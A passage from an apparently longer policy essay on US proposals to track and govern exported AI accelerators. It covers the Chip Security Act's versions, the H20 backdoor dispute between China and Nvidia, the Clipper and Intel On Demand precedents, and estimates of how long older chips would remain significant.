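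A law could override that veto, but Nvidia also has influence over laws. In 2025 it led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed an export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual US defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The size that gives Nvidia this influence also makes it the obvious target for new controls. In early December 2026, lawmakers of both parties questioned Huang about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and support for new controls grew.

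US legislators have so far avoided applying a rule to TSMC, which might seem a better place for one because so many designs pass through its factories. Representative Bill Huizenga offered the most detailed recent wording of the Chip Security Act in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). That wording is not to be read as directing the government to apply the requirements to a company that only fabricates chips. The designer would be responsible, although a contractor's test machine may move the chip into its production state.

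Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own accelerators for their cloud businesses, and often own the chips too. When they do, they can adopt permanent states for their own security without persuading a customer, but they also have no independent buyer to complain if they do it badly. Under the June amendment, such a company might satisfy the tracking requirement without changing its chips, because one permitted method is a periodic statement by a US-based company that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment calls these statements "attestations", although the company makes them rather than the chip.

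To use this method, the company must keep secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. OpenTitan records these stages, among others, as lifecycle states. Under the amendment, the company vouches for them, and no record in the hardware is required.

### The H20 dispute

China's dispute with Nvidia shows that a foreign buyer's government can raise security concerns about a chip before any governance lock exists. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia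 had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It did not publish technical evidence of a backdoor.

On 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. He called a hardwired kill switch a permanent flaw beyond the user's control, and argued that criminals and hostile states would try to exploit it. He accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

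This objection applies much more to some permanent states than to others. When a maker permanently closes a chip's debug port before sale, nobody gains power over the later owner, and the owner is probably safer. A terminal state that an outsider could trigger after the sale would be a kill switch. Makers could therefore sincerely support permanent debug closure while opposing terminal states that outsiders can trigger.

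In the weeks after the summons, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. By October Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The backdoor allegation can't explain the whole drop, because Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and US rules had kept Nvidia's best chips out of the country for years. But the tracking bill had only been introduced in Congress when the regulator acted, so a proposal was enough to make an existing product look suspect.

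Publishing the H20's lifecycle states would not have answered China's question, which was whether the chip had a function that Nvidia had not disclosed. A lifecycle record can prove that a chip has entered a particular state, but it cannot rule out undisclosed functions.

Rival suppliers matter most to buyers who expect the rules to tighten. A buyer may well choose an unrestricted chip over a somewhat better one that a foreign government controls. The June amendment would address this risk by having the Commerce Department assess foreign competitors every year and letting it waive the requirements if unregulated foreign chips put US makers at too great a disadvantage. A waiver could end a reporting duty immediately, but it could not reverse the permanent state of chips whose makers had already set the fuses.

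The amendment also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. If makers put a governance state only into exported chips, foreign buyers would get a visibly inferior product. If they put it into every chip, American buyers would pay for hardware that supports a rule they didn't have to follow.

### Locks that buyers could refuse

Reber cited the Clipper chip as a warning, as CNAS had in its report. The Clinton administration announced Clipper in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen with legal authority. Each chip had a unique key programmed at the factory. Two government agencies each held half of the information needed to reconstruct the key, and officials could combine the halves to decrypt a call.

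The Clipper chip is probably the closest precedent for a governing authority taking part in provisioning. Use was voluntary outside government, and hardly anyone adopted it. AT&T built telephones with the chip, but the government was the main customer. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could use the chip's encryption without giving officials usable access. The government had effectively abandoned Clipper by 1996.

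Dividing the key between two agencies protected buyers from misuse by a single agency, but it did not win them over because they objected to any official access. They could also get strong encryption elsewhere, some of it free.

Intel's experience involved charging for locked features rather than surveillance. In 2010 it tested a $50 upgrade that unlocked features already present in a cheap desktop processor, and it dropped the scheme the following year. It tried again in January 2023 with Intel On Demand, launched alongside new Xeon server processors. Customers could pay after purchase to activate built-in circuits for tasks such as compression and encryption, and the processor checked a signed licence before enabling a feature.

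On Demand seems to have ended. In late 2025 Intel archived the programme's public code and removed most of the material about it from its website, without fully explaining why. Customers may simply have had little use for the extra circuits. The programme still shows that a large maker can sell processors with functions that stay off until it issues a licence. But it isn't evidence that buyers like the arrangement, even when every change gives them more than they had before, and a governance lock would usually give them less.

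Buyers of telephones and server processors had easy alternatives. Companies that want the newest accelerators often have to wait for them, and many have written their software for Nvidia's chips. They might accept a lock that would have made a less sought-after product fail. But they would accept it only while accelerators were scarce and good substitutes were lacking, and a permanent state would remain in the chip after that.

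### What the US bills would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Successive versions have become less demanding, as the table shows.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Method | Location verification on every covered export | Inspections, company statements, location checks or other approved methods |
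| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years, then annually for three years |
| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It may require them |
| Disabling chips | Study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function | No instruction to require a kill switch |

The last row is the most relevant to permanent states. A study of how to change the functions of smuggled chips could have led to some kind of disabling state, but the House amendment no longer names that subject. Under the amendment, the law also could not be read as an instruction to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Congress would be declining to order such measures without quite banning them, and lawyers could argue about whether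 the Commerce Department might still choose them under other powers.

The first requirement also depends on techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, so a circuit that designers had not yet added to their chips would not qualify.

The milder form of the bill has wide support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the final text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Negotiators may have changed the June wording. The defence bill was not yet law by 9 December, but The Business Times described Congress as on track to pass it within days.

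Two other chip measures are in the same package:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The package would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Shepardson and Freifeld also report a plan to require licences for remote access to AI chips. The requirement would cover a case that location checks cannot, in which a company in China rents a chip that never leaves a permitted data centre. Beijing has opposed the package since at least July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its objection to adding the three measures to the defence bill.

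None of these measures, as published or reported, requires a permanent lifecycle state. Two concern who may buy chips and manufacturing equipment. The third concerns where chips are, which a lifecycle record doesn't include. A chip's permanent identity would support a location check, but accelerators already have permanent identities.

Legislators may ask for more control later. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who has designed chips, planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a licence. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, doesn't go that far. Foster now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, though this would still be a changeable state rather than a permanent one.

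### Do the makers think tracking is possible?

The industry publicly argues that Congress is moving too fast. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that costly and unproven features could damage trust in American chips. A letter from CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with experts from NIST and the industry before writing any requirement into law.

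Foster gave a different account of what Nvidia, a member of the association, says in private. In a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised by Newsroom America, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but reacted in technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but it fits with other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on H100s.

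The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A prototype shows that a chip can answer a timed message, but not that millions of chips will keep doing so reliably in buildings run by people who may want to cheat. The campaign group replies that nobody can test a system at global scale before deploying it, so requiring such tests would block any mandate indefinitely.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology assess location verification in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). They conclude that it is affordable, though not cheap, and would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs. They also find significant shortcomings that they think the debate has neglected. They prefer a central system of timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

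CSET recommends that regulators first let each company choose its own method, then decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This approach suits a changeable system, because a maker that committed its method to permanent memory at the start of the testing period could not adjust it at the end.

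Makers' likely objection to permanent states is commercial rather than technical. They already use fuses, and Caliptra's lifecycle controller is a published design. But a maker that accepted a state chosen by a government would have to explain it to every foreign customer, and the H20 dispute suggests that some of them would object.

### How long would older chips matter?

Even if everyone agreed, a new hardware requirement would take years to cover most AI computing. For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to lose their importance.

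Recent growth in sales offers a check on the figure for older chips. If the computing power sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, the rate Epoch AI found, and owners keep all their chips, the total in use also doubles every nine months. Chips sold before the change would then provide this share of all computing power:

- older chips' share = 1 ÷ 2^(*t* ÷ 0.75), where *t* is the number of years since the change

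The table below applies this formula to current growth and to two cases in which growth slows on the day of the change. It assumes that every chip sold afterwards has the new hardware.

| Growth in sales after the change | Older chips' share after 2.7 years | After 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 9 months | 8% | 3% |
| Doubles every 18 months | 17% | 9% |
| No growth | 29% | 22% |

At the current pace, Petrie and Aarne's range looks reasonable and perhaps slightly cautious, but it depends heavily on the boom continuing. If sales stopped growing, older chips would still supply more than a fifth of all computing power after 3.9 years.

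Though a small share, the 3% in the first row is as much computing power as the whole world had on the day of the change, and a government that wanted to avoid the new rules could try to collect it. If the design stage were delayed, the stock of older chips would, at current growth, become 2.5 times as large in one year and 40 times as large in four. A 40-fold increase seems unlikely while memory is scarce, but even much slower growth would add many older chips with each year of delay.

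The deadlines in the June amendment could use up most of those four years. Commerce would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post criticizing an earlier version with the same deadlines, therefore puts the worst case at about four years. If the law took effect in December 2026, Commerce might not impose the requirement until December 2030. If older chips then took 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their importance, that would happen between August 2033 and November 2034.

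Permanent lifecycle states should need less design time than flexHEG, which requires a new processor and a protective enclosure. But a maker would still have to add the circuits, test them and wait for the next generation of chips. The proposed ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China could lapse after 18 months, quite possibly before any chip designed to enforce it had shipped.
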